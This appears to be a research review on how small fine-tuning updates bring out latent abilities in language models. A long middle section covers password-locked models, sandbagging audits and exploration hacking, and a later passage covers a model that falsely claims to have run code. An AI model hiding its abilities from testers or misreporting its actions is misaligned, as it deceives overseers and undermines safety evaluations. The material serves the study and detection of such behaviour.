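The mixing table $M$ is a weighted sum of small, fixed random tables $P_i$, and training adjusts only the coefficients $v_i$. Many weight tables can share the same $v_i$, so a handful of numbers can adjust the whole network.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba already trained as an assistant. (It has 7.6 billion weights, though the paper's abstract gives 8 billion.) The test was GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Before further training, the model solved 76% of the problems. Reinforcement learning with 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised this to 91%, and 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. According to Morris and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times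 larger to match reinforcement learning.

The size of the gain depends on the starting score. In experiments with harder training problems, the same paper lists the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, a figure from an earlier study. From that baseline, training 13 numbers gained the model less than four points. The two baselines may differ because of the prompt or the required answer format. If so, much of the 15-point gain in the headline result could come from learning how to present an answer.

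The gains on harder tests are more convincing. MATH500 and AMC23 contain competition problems, and AIME24 comes from a difficult American competition for school students. The average in the table covers these three tests plus GSM8K and two other mathematics tests.

| Trained numbers | MATH500 | AIME24 | AMC23 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
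| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 numbers recovered about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 recovered 87%. The top and bottom rows again come from the earlier study, so some of the differences may come from how each group ran the tests.

Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs fewer trained parameters than supervised fine-tuning because the model has less to learn. A demonstration contains a correct method along with its writer's wording and layout, and supervised fine-tuning pushes the model to reproduce all of it because nothing marks which parts matter. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, and the only outside information is the reward, which carries at most one bit per attempt when solutions are graded right or wrong. Over many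 attempts, the reward consistently reinforces the features that lead to correct answers, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out.

They present this as a hypothesis and note that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently from their supervised training, which used solutions from elsewhere. A later experiment suggests that it does. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) had a model with a small adapter write its own answers while a stronger teacher model gave feedback on every token. On mathematics, this gave 10% higher training rewards than reinforcement learning on the same kind of adapter. A small update can therefore hold a detailed signal, at least when the model is trained on its own text. But their adapter had 3,984 numbers, so the result doesn't show what would happen with 13.

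Qwen may also have seen similar problems during pretraining. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility because Qwen reached about 82% on GSM8K with a single trained number. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well, and barely improved with fewer than five. Familiarity with this kind of test may therefore explain some of Qwen's advantage, though differences in architecture could also explain it. Llama still reached 85% with 500 trained numbers, which makes it less likely that the whole effect is peculiar to Qwen. All of these tests were in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues say the finding may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

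### What a small update can guarantee

Zhu and colleagues used TinyLoRA for a different purpose, which was to prove that a fine-tuned model will do well on new tasks like the ones it trained on. The proof relies on the small number of possible short updates. If an update takes $C$ bits to write down, there are at most $2^C$ updates of that length, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit a huge training set by luck. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

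$$\text{accuracy on new tasks} \ge \text{training accuracy} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of training tasks and $n$ the number of answers sampled for each. In the mathematics experiment, $m$ was 456,285, $n$ was 64, $C$ was 7,726 bits and $\delta$ was 0.05. The formula then subtracts about 8.6 percentage points from the training accuracy. With an update of a million bits it would subtract 98 points, and the guarantee would be worthless. (The published bounds subtract about two points more, because Zhu and colleagues estimated training accuracy from a sample of tasks.)

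Researchers started from Qwen3.5-4B and worked in four areas, which were mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and turning questions into database queries. In each area they trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with an ordinary adapter, passed its skill to a TinyLoRA student, and then rounded each of the student's trained numbers to one of five values. The final updates took up about 3,400 to 8,000 bits, less than a kilobyte each, and the students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the untrained model.

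In mathematics, the update contained only about 0.017 bits per training problem, so the student cannot have stored the answers and must have picked up something that applies across problems. That could be an existing skill that the student started to use more reliably, so the small size of the update doesn't show that the capabilities are new, although Zhu and colleagues describe them that way.

Learning the answer format could also explain some of the gain. The database task, which improved most, required the final query to be inside a particular pair of tags. When Zhu and colleagues tested each student in the other areas, the mathematics student did best, with a guaranteed score on general knowledge 25.9 points above the untrained model's accuracy. The mathematics and general knowledge tasks both require the final answer in the same kind of marked box, so the student may have carried over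 its use of the box as well as better reasoning.

### Small gains at every step

Morris and colleagues theorize that 13 numbers could be enough because the model may already have the knowledge in its weights and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. On a long task, a change of style can turn failure into success.

Suppose a task has ten steps, any mistake ruins the answer, and the model gets each step right independently with probability $p$. The model then succeeds with probability $p^{10}$, which is about 11% when $p = 0.80$ and about 74% when $p = 0.97$. The table gives the same calculation for tasks with more or fewer steps.

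| Steps in the task | Success at 80% per step | Success at 97% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 51% | 91% |
| 10 | 11% | 74% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 22% |

A model that went from fairly good to very good at single steps would seem to have gained a new ability if it were tested only on fifty-step tasks.

A simple change to the model can raise the probability of a correct step from 80% to 97%, which takes the odds from 4 to 1 to about 32 to 1. A language model turns internal scores into probabilities, and adding about 2.1 to the score of the correct continuation multiplies its odds by eight. If the network already had some internal signal for "this step looks right" but gave it too little weight, training a single number could in principle produce this increase.

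A habit of checking would have the same effect. A model that makes a mistake in 20% of steps, but notices and repairs 85% of those mistakes, gets $0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.85 = 0.97$ of its steps right. It needs no new mathematics, provided that it can recognise and correct its own errors. But if the model always gets nine steps right and lacks the knowledge for the tenth, its success rate is zero, and extra care will not help.

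*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) investigates where reasoning models get their habit of backtracking, or going back to correct themselves. A network's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, and researchers can push the model towards a behaviour by adding a fixed list of the same length, called a steering vector. The experimenters computed a steering vector for backtracking from the internal states of the base model, which had no reasoning training. Adding this vector to the reasoning model's states reliably made it backtrack, about as much as a vector computed from its own states did. Adding either vector to the base model's states did not make it backtrack.

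The base model thus already had the internal signal, and reasoning training connected it to going back and trying again. The paper conjectures that the vector represents a more abstract concept that the two models use differently.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests a bolder version of this idea with a hybrid of two models. The base model writes all the text, while a signal from the reasoning model determines when to add one of several steering vectors, each inducing a particular reasoning behaviour. If the hybrid performs like the reasoning model, that would suggest reasoning training mainly taught the model when to use abilities it already had. One weakness is that the experimenters trained the vectors on the reasoning model's text, at the points where the two models disagreed, so the vectors could carry some of the reasoning model's skill as well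 as anything already in the base model.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector at one layer of a model, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. At many of the layers, this recovered a substantial part of the reasoning gain from full fine-tuning. Vectors trained on one model often kept some of their effect in a closely related model, which suggests that further training largely preserves the relevant directions.

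### Old circuits and new connections

Earlier studies of what changes inside a fine-tuned network mostly found that it keeps using the abilities it already has. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they had built in themselves. One model could count how often the letter *a* appears in a string. They fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*, using strings in which *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*. The model could answer correctly by counting *a* as before and adding one, which is roughly what it learned to do. When they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count *a* again and got worse at the new task. They called the small addition a *wrapper* around the old ability.

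The same group also fine-tuned small story-writing models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. One of these models put a twist in 12% of its stories before the retraining and in 56% after 30 training steps. A control model pretrained on stories without twists also started at 12% but had reached only 31% by then. The first model's faster improvement suggests that it had kept much of what it needed to write twists. But the old abilities did not always survive fine-tuning so well, and higher learning rates could alter them more deeply.

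In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested how well the original Llama-7B language model could remember what is in each of seven boxes after reading sentences such as "The apple is in box F". Llama got 66% right, and versions fine-tuned on unrelated arithmetic got 82%. Prakash and colleagues traced the ability to a *circuit*, a group of components that perform a task together. This circuit consisted of 72 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. With only these same 72 heads active, the arithmetic-trained models still got 72% or 73% right.

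Prakash and colleagues report that the old circuit achieves 88% or 89% of the full performance. This is correct but slightly misleading as a measure of what fine-tuning added, because the old circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 points of the 16-point improvement. Searching the fine-tuned models directly found circuits with 175 heads, roughly the old 72 plus about a hundred more. The extra heads seem to contribute a good deal to performance, although the overall method of tracking boxes by their position in the text stayed the same.

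Both studies may understate how much fine-tuning can change. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier researchers often chose tasks the pretrained model was already good at. They picked five kinds of mathematics problem, such as adding numbers and finding the least common multiple, that small pretrained models did badly on. After fine-tuning on thousands of examples, the circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between components changed at two to three times the rate of the components themselves. Wang and colleagues conclude that new circuits had formed.

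This result shows that fine-tuning can do more than strengthen what is there, but it does not contradict the evidence for latent abilities. Models that start out bad at arithmetic and train on thousands of sums may simply be learning arithmetic. Wang and colleagues also defined a circuit as the most important 5% of connections, so a small shift in a connection's importance could move it in or out of the circuit. Many connections could therefore enter or leave the circuit without a large change in the weights.

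The evidence from reasoning models is also mixed. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared the circuits that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model used for competition mathematics before and after further training. Many attention heads joined the circuit after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and far fewer did after reinforcement learning. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning needs a larger update than reinforcement learning. But the heads that joined were already in the network, and may already have been useful for something else.

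### Does a small update prove that the ability was already there?

Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each come to 208 bits, or 26 bytes, so training can produce at most $2^{208}$ (about $4 \times 10^{62}$) different versions of the model. The pretrained weights and the adapter's design determine all of these versions before training begins, and training only chooses among them. As plain text, 26 bytes would hold about four or five words, far too few to explain how to solve school mathematics. Nearly everything the final model uses to solve the problems must therefore come from the frozen weights.

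This is a strong argument, but it shows that the network already had the material for the ability, which is slightly different from showing that it had the ability itself. A computer can run a short program that nobody has written yet, but few people would say it already has the ability that the program would give it. Similarly, the right 13 numbers might make a frozen network combine its parts to do something it had never done before.

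This seems unlikely for Qwen's mathematics, because the model was already solving most of the GSM8K problems and nearly two thirds of MATH500. Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to reward, so any model that improves through a right-or-wrong reward must already have been solving some of the training problems some of the time.

Finding the update took far more information than the update contains. For GSM8K, Morris and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems, going through them three times and sampling four solutions per problem each time. That makes 90,000 attempts, and so up to 90,000 bits of reward, for an update of 208 bits. They also tried several learning rates for each update size and kept the best. Similarly, a six-digit combination contains only about 20 bits, but somebody who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations. Zhu and colleagues deliberately separate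 the search from the final update by having a teacher with a much larger adapter explore, and counting only the size of the student's final update.

The experimenter guides this search by choosing the task, reward and training problems, which all carry information about the desired behaviour. A reward for correct final answers steers the model towards mathematics without showing it the method. A teacher that gives feedback on every token can show much more of the method. In both cases, the size of the update limits how much of this information the model can gain, so a skill that would take thousands of facts to teach cannot have come from a 208-bit update.

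A small update could teach a model a skill if the model lacks only one short fact. Suppose a model can operate a piece of software perfectly but doesn't know its six-digit access code. An update of 20 bits could supply the code and raise the success rate from almost zero to 100%, even though the code wasn't latent in the model. A tiny update could also teach a conversion factor or a single unfamiliar symbol.

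A large update, like a high EDL, is weak evidence that the model lacked an ability before fine-tuning. Someone who tried only supervised fine-tuning with tiny adapters would have greatly underestimated Qwen's latent abilities.

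## Experiments on models whose hidden ability is known

We can't tell how much a test underestimates an ordinary model's ability, because we don't know the best score the model could reach. If fine-tuning raises a score from 30% to 60%, the model's limit might be 60%, or it might be 90%, in which case fine-tuning brought out only half of the hidden ability. One way around this is to take a model with a known ability, hide that ability on purpose, and measure how much fine-tuning brings back.

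Greenblatt and colleagues introduced this method with what they call password-locked models, which perform well only when a particular phrase is in the prompt. The experimenters know the phrase, so they can measure the hidden ability directly and then try to bring it out without the phrase. The share of the hidden performance that an attempt recovers is

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

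where $s_{\text{locked}}$ and $s_{\text{password}}$ are the locked model's scores without and with the password, and $s_{\text{after}}$ is its score without the password after the attempt. If those scores are 10%, 60% and 55%, the attempt recovered 90%.

### Locking and unlocking

Greenblatt and colleagues made and tested a locked model in four steps:

1. They prepared a strong model for the task. For programming, they took Deepseek Coder, which has seven billion weights, and trained it further on solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4.
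2. They trained a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B with one billion weights, to imitate the strong model's answers. It did this badly, but it did attempt the task.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original Deepseek model on both sets of answers. If the prompt contained the password, the answer to imitate came from the strong model, and otherwise it came from the weak one.
4. They fine-tuned the locked model on other problems, without using the password, and measured how many new problems it solved.

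The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" It doesn't help solve a problem, so any large improvement it causes must come from ability the model already has. Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, to teach the model to respond only to the right one.

| Task | Locked model | Demonstrations | Result of supervised fine-tuning |
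|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Deepseek Coder 7B | GPT-4's solutions | One demonstration often recovers most of the hidden performance |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Deepseek Math 7B | GPT-4's solutions | One demonstration often recovers most of the hidden performance |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | Deepseek Coder 7B | GPT-4's explanations of bugs it had put in | Quick improvement that stops well below the ceiling |
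| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | The correct letters | Recovering most of the hidden performance takes a few hundred demonstrations |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple choice needs more demonstrations because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. They trained on each small set many times, which worked best.

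The bug explanations fell short because the demonstrations came from GPT-4. The strong model had been trained partly by reinforcement learning and explained bugs better than a model could after supervised training on GPT-4's explanations. When the experimenters used the strong model's own explanations as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to its ceiling.

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations often recovers only part of a hidden ability. After training on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often remained far below their scores with the password, and adding more of Llama's answers did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Their result weakens the conclusions from such a test,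 because the newer model may be capable of much more than the demonstrations show.

### From one kind of problem to others

A tester may have good demonstrations for only some of the problems that matter. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single area and tested them on others. In mathematics, training on one topic or difficulty level restored performance on the others as well as training on a mixture did. The gains also usually carried over between MMLU subjects, though less evenly, and between programming and mathematics in a model locked on both.

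More surprisingly, demonstrations from one area improved performance in the others even when each area had its own password and the models had been trained so that one area's password left performance in the others poor. The experimenters suggest that the model represents "the right answer" in general more prominently than the right answer in a particular area, such as biology. However, separate passwords hid ability less completely than a single password did, particularly where the areas were hard to tell apart, so some of the spread may reflect poor locking.

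In another version, the format of the problem replaced the password. The model was trained to solve problems well in English with standard mathematical notation and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish examples was enough for it to solve Spanish problems well, although the training that locked the model had never included a good answer in that format.

### When testers can grade answers but not write them

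A tester who lacks good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can still use reinforcement learning. In the simplest version Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the locked model answered 640 problems in each round and was then trained on the best 64 answers, for up to 50 rounds. Correct answers scored one and incorrect answers zero, with ties broken at random.

This depends heavily on how often the model succeeds at the start. If it solves 10% of the problems, it produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the first training set. If it solves 1%, it produces about six, and wrong answers fill the other 58 places. The model may still improve, because about 10% of the training set is correct, compared with 1% of the answers it originally produced.

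Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and bug explanation when the locked model's visible performance was good enough. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, and it failed when the locked model produced random tokens. Training on a few answers of middling quality before reinforcement learning often helped a great deal.

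A later paper, *Exploration Hacking* (2026), found a similar contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Supervised training on filtered answers from a model with 4 billion weights fully restored the programming ability of a locked model with 14 billion weights, while reinforcement learning failed on the more strongly locked version. Demonstrations from a weaker model can therefore be enough to restore a hidden ability. The filtering may explain why these demonstrations worked better than Llama's answers, many of which were wrong.

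### Improvement from two bad answers

Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak model, expecting no improvement. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. In another experiment, they locked a mathematics model to imitate a model with two billion weights, then trained it for 200 steps on just two of that model's poor answers. The locked model memorized both answers and improved substantially on other problems.

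The team tested several explanations for the effect. Adding noise to the weights or rescaling them did not raise the score, as random changes should have if the training had simply damaged a fragile lock. The effect also appeared in models trained only to imitate a weak model, with no password, so the password was not responsible. The team also tested whether memorizing an answer makes a model favour its most predictable responses, which might happen to be the correct ones. If so, training the locked model to imitate more predictable weak answers as well should have reduced the effect, but it did not.

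One explanation partly succeeded. Even a bad solution contains some good steps, and the hidden strong behaviour predicts the tokens in those steps better than the imitation of the weak model does, so memorizing the solution may strengthen the hidden behaviour. When the team excluded these tokens from training, the effect fell by about half. They have no good explanation for the other half and describe many of these results as preliminary.

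Two bad answers can teach a model almost no mathematics, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from what the model could already do. The single good demonstrations may also have worked partly by disrupting the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues think this explains only a small part of their main results, because training on bad answers helped much less than training on good demonstrations and worked best after four times as many passes through the data.

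### Harder locks

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that unlocking a test model isn't evidence of a strong method if the model is very easy to unlock. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built test models that were harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking, which trains the model so that its internal processing is disrupted when the password is absent. They then compared prompting, steering (changing the model's internal states as it runs) and fine-tuning as ways to unlock them.

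On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both the ordinary locked models and the more resistant ones, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked for the more resistant model. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester can do it, and their results suggest that combining methods helps.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, repeated the multiple-choice comparison on eleven ordinary locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden performance, while random noise recovered at most 3%. Steering recovered 94% to 101% once they stopped adding a fixed amount to the internal state and instead set one quantity at each of five layers to the value it has when the password is present.

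As the quantity moved from its locked to its unlocked value in one small model, accuracy stayed low for about half the distance, rose steeply and then levelled off, so the lock behaved much like a switch. In models locked on two sets of questions, a setting found on one set generally worked about as well on the other. This may help explain why demonstrations in one area unlocked abilities in others in the earlier experiments.

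The same paper contains the clearest failure of fine-tuning. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model, and with the password its accuracy was within four points of the original's, so the ability was still there. Without the password, no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the hidden performance. Fine-tuning succeeded in *The Elicitation Game*, but on programming and with separately trained models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Le and colleagues' result still shows that an unsuccessful fine-tuning run can't prove that an ability is absent.

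Other evidence also suggests that standard methods can fail to recover all of a model's hidden ability. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, grouped attention heads whose activity tends to vary together, then looked for the heads that lost the most links within their group when a model underperformed. Using this information improved existing methods based on prompts and weight changes, so those methods alone had not recovered the full ability in their tests.

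### An audit that included ordinary models

All these experimenters knew which models were hiding an ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a more realistic exercise with outside partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging, or concealing their true ability during a test.

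Two of the five models had hidden abilities. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, trained to imitate a Llama model with eight billion. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on computer-security puzzles. The other three had no hidden abilities, though the first team had given two of them odd behaviors, such as switching languages, to mislead the investigators.

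Without training the models, the investigators classified one of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing. Once they were allowed to fine-tune, they chose one correct solution by Anthropic's Claude for each task, trained the model on it repeatedly and kept the version that scored highest. Cedar improved so much that they identified it, but they still got only two of the five right. They ran out of time to try this with Oak on the security puzzles. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

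Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so training on a single demonstration had raised it by far more than the lock was hiding. Cedar, too, always scored higher after this training than with its password. The password only restores a strong model's usual performance, and that model may have other latent abilities. A password-locked model's maximum ability is therefore unknown, even though the ability hidden by the lock is known. Recovering 100% of the hidden performance means only that the lock no longer lowers the model's score.

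The models that hid nothing also improved. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions. The small Llama model that the investigators used as a trusted comparison gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, and gained the same amount when trained on a programming solution instead. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one game. However, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen, which makes these scores weak evidence of ability at the game.

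A large gain after fine-tuning doesn't show that a model was sandbagging, since models that aren't sandbagging underperform too. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing hidden underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and advise developers to train models on demonstrations of the test task as a precaution. This would make the score more accurate even if nobody learned why the earlier one was low.

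They also found that training on one task does not always improve performance on others. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks barely brought out its hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen good performance spread from one area to another, but their models were locked in every area, whereas Oak had underperformed in only one.

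### From artificial locks to natural gaps

Most of the locks came from briefly training a finished model. Le and colleagues, for example, used only 160 to 240 questions to lock each of their multiple-choice models. Jain and colleagues' work on wrappers suggests that such training can leave the older ability nearly intact. An ability hidden for some other reason may not have a single mechanism that turns it on.

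Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether networks locked from the start of training are harder to unlock than networks locked after ordinary training. They used tiny networks with 18 million weights, trained to apply a series of simple functions to digits. Networks locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small. This is somewhat reassuring, although a toy task may be a poor guide to how a large model stores an ability it never uses.

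The experimenters had trained the locked models to give excellent answers whenever the password appeared, so good performance was already well practised. In an ordinary model, the same ability might be much less accessible and need more examples. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about accidental gaps than about deliberate sandbagging. Even for sandbagging, they recommend only a moderate change of opinion where good demonstrations exist, and a smaller one where testers can only grade answers.

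Some evidence comes from gaps that nobody created on purpose, but it concerns tendencies rather than abilities. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that occasionally claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier, very large search had found prompts that trigger this behaviour, but none that make the model rage at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour while changing only 5% of an adapter's parameters. False claims about code reached 64% of the level produced by training the whole adapter, and the other two behaviours did not appear. When they trained the whole adapter, the difference between the behaviours disappeared.

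So the small amount of training needed to bring out a behavior can reveal a natural tendency, just as it can reveal an artificial lock. But the model could presumably already write all three kinds of text, just some more readily than others, and learning to rant is quite different from learning to solve a hard problem.

The shortage of demonstrations is harder to overcome. Nearly all the successes with supervised fine-tuning relied on correct answers from people or from another model that could already do the task. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of every available person and model, nobody can write the demonstrations. Testers could use weaker answers, but fine-tuning on Llama's answers left much of the locked models' ability hidden. Taylor and colleagues add that ideal demonstrations may be infeasible to produce for open-ended work such as research, and that training a reasoning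 model to imitate another model's solutions could disrupt its distinctive way of working.

Grading an answer is often easier than demonstrating a good one. A mathematician may be able to check a proof she could not have found, and a program can be run against tests. Testers can then use reinforcement learning, provided that the model sometimes succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their experiments may again overstate how well this works, because the locked models' poor answers imitated a weak model that had learned from the strong one. An ordinary model might never produce a good answer by chance. If nobody can demonstrate or grade good answers, testers have to train the model on other tasks and hope that the improvement spreads, which it did for Cedar but not for Oak.

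## How far a few examples go in ordinary models

An ordinary model has no password that reveals its full ability, so nobody knows in advance how much of that ability is latent. Researchers have to estimate it from how the model's performance changes after a small amount of training. They have tried this most often with competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

### A thousand worked solutions

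In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems, and had a Google model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They filtered out most of the questions that Qwen models could already answer, then picked 1,000 of the rest from across 50 fields, favouring those with long solutions. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

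For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, keeping those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. Human experts and several models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, wrote candidate solutions, and the team kept the ones that best explained and checked their steps. They trained the same Qwen model on these examples and, for comparison, on two much larger public datasets.

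| Training set for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME24 before | AIME24 after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 1,000 solutions | 26.7% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| LIMO, 817 solutions | 16.5% | 57.1% | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 solutions | 16.5% | 50.2% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 solutions | 16.5% | 6.5% | 79.4% | 59.2% |

The s1 model reached 56.7% on AIME24 when the experimenters stopped it from finishing early. Whenever it generated the marker that ends its reasoning, their program replaced the marker with the word "Wait".

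The two groups report scores for Qwen on AIME24 before fine-tuning that differ by ten points. They used different test settings, and AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. This difference is too small to explain the gains. LIMO's abstract reports an improvement from 6.5% to 57.1%, but 6.5% is Qwen's score after fine-tuning on NuminaMath, which made it worse than the original model.

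The solutions seem to have worked mainly as examples of how to approach a problem. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in s1 correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they cared more about the reasoning process. They hypothesize that Qwen could already reason after pretraining and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same model, presents this hypothesis as a finding.

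However, a thousand long solutions contain a lot of information. If each were 5,000 tokens long and the model before fine-tuning needed an average of half a bit to encode each token, the full set would take 2.5 million bits, compared with at most 100 bits for fifty four-option labels. Much of that information would be unpredictable wording, but the model could still learn something from the rest.

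A comparison in *LIMO* is better evidence that the ability was latent. Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and number of weights as the Qwen2.5 model, on the same 817 solutions. It reached only 10.0% on AIME24 and 60.4% on MATH500. If most of the ability had come from the solutions, the older model should have scored closer to the newer one. Qwen2.5 had seen better mathematics and code in pretraining, though the two models probably also differed in their later training.

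The choice of examples also mattered, at least on the hardest test. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 solutions at random, the model scored 36.7% on AIME24. When they spread the 1,000 evenly over fields and ignored difficulty, it scored 26.7%, the same as Qwen's score before fine-tuning. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 56 times as much computing as training on 1,000. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so these comparisons are rough. On MATH500, the model scored above 90% with every set.

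### A single problem, attempted a million times

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used reinforcement learning to train models on a single problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

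One of the problems that worked well asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model usually got everything right up to the last step, which was to calculate the cube root of 2,048. It gave 12.7 as its answer 57.8% of the time. Training the model towards the official answer, 12.8, worked even though that answer is slightly wrong.

The model attempted its one training problem, the sail problem, 1,024 times per training step, or more than a million times in total. It solved the problem almost every time before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept rising for over a thousand steps. By the end, its reasoning on the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, while its solutions to other problems were still readable.

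Much of the gain did not depend on the reward for solving the problem. Wang and colleagues ran the training with no reward for correct answers, leaving only a term that encourages varied output, and the MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%. Rewarding the absurd answer 929725 gave 64.4%, and rewarding 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes produces, gave 57.0%. Rewarding the official answer in the same series of runs gave 74.8%, so the reward for solving the sail problem accounts for about 11 points of a 39-point gain.

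The untrained model often failed in ways that had little to do with mathematics. On one test problem it repeated the question, then printed "Highlight" over and over and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement, including the improvement from training on the full set, to fixing such faults. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 40.8% to only 45.8% when trained on one problem and 43.2% when trained on 1,209.

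*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result to other subjects. Training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology, and a synthetic problem that combined several fields worked better than any natural one. A single mathematics problem contains almost no biology, so the gains in biology must have come from a general way of working or answering.

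### When the same data fails

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* compares three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct after fine-tuning on 29 reasoning traces (solutions with all the intermediate thinking) from DeepSeek R1. The version with 32 billion weights recovered substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse at solving problems, even though they had learned to write more like R1 and were better at predicting traces they had not seen.

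A reasoning style helps only a model that can make use of it. In the earlier example, a habit of checking raised a model's accuracy per step from 80% to 97%, because the model repaired most of its mistakes. A weaker model fine-tuned on the same 29 traces might repair only 20% of its mistakes and spoil 15% of its correct steps. Its accuracy would then fall from 80% to $0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.20 = 72\%$.

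The experimenters tested whether the large model did better just because it had more weights to train. They trained only a rank-1 adapter on the 32-billion-weight model. The adapter has roughly 10 million weights, 0.03% as many as the full model and far fewer than the smallest model has in total, but the large model still improved substantially.

Small models can learn from reasoning traces if they get enough of them. He, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, trained two small models on a reasoning model's solutions to competitive programming problems. The models got worse with a little data, then improved steadily with more. The training seems to have taught them a new skill rather than unlocked one they already had. An early drop in performance therefore doesn't show that a model can't learn the skill.

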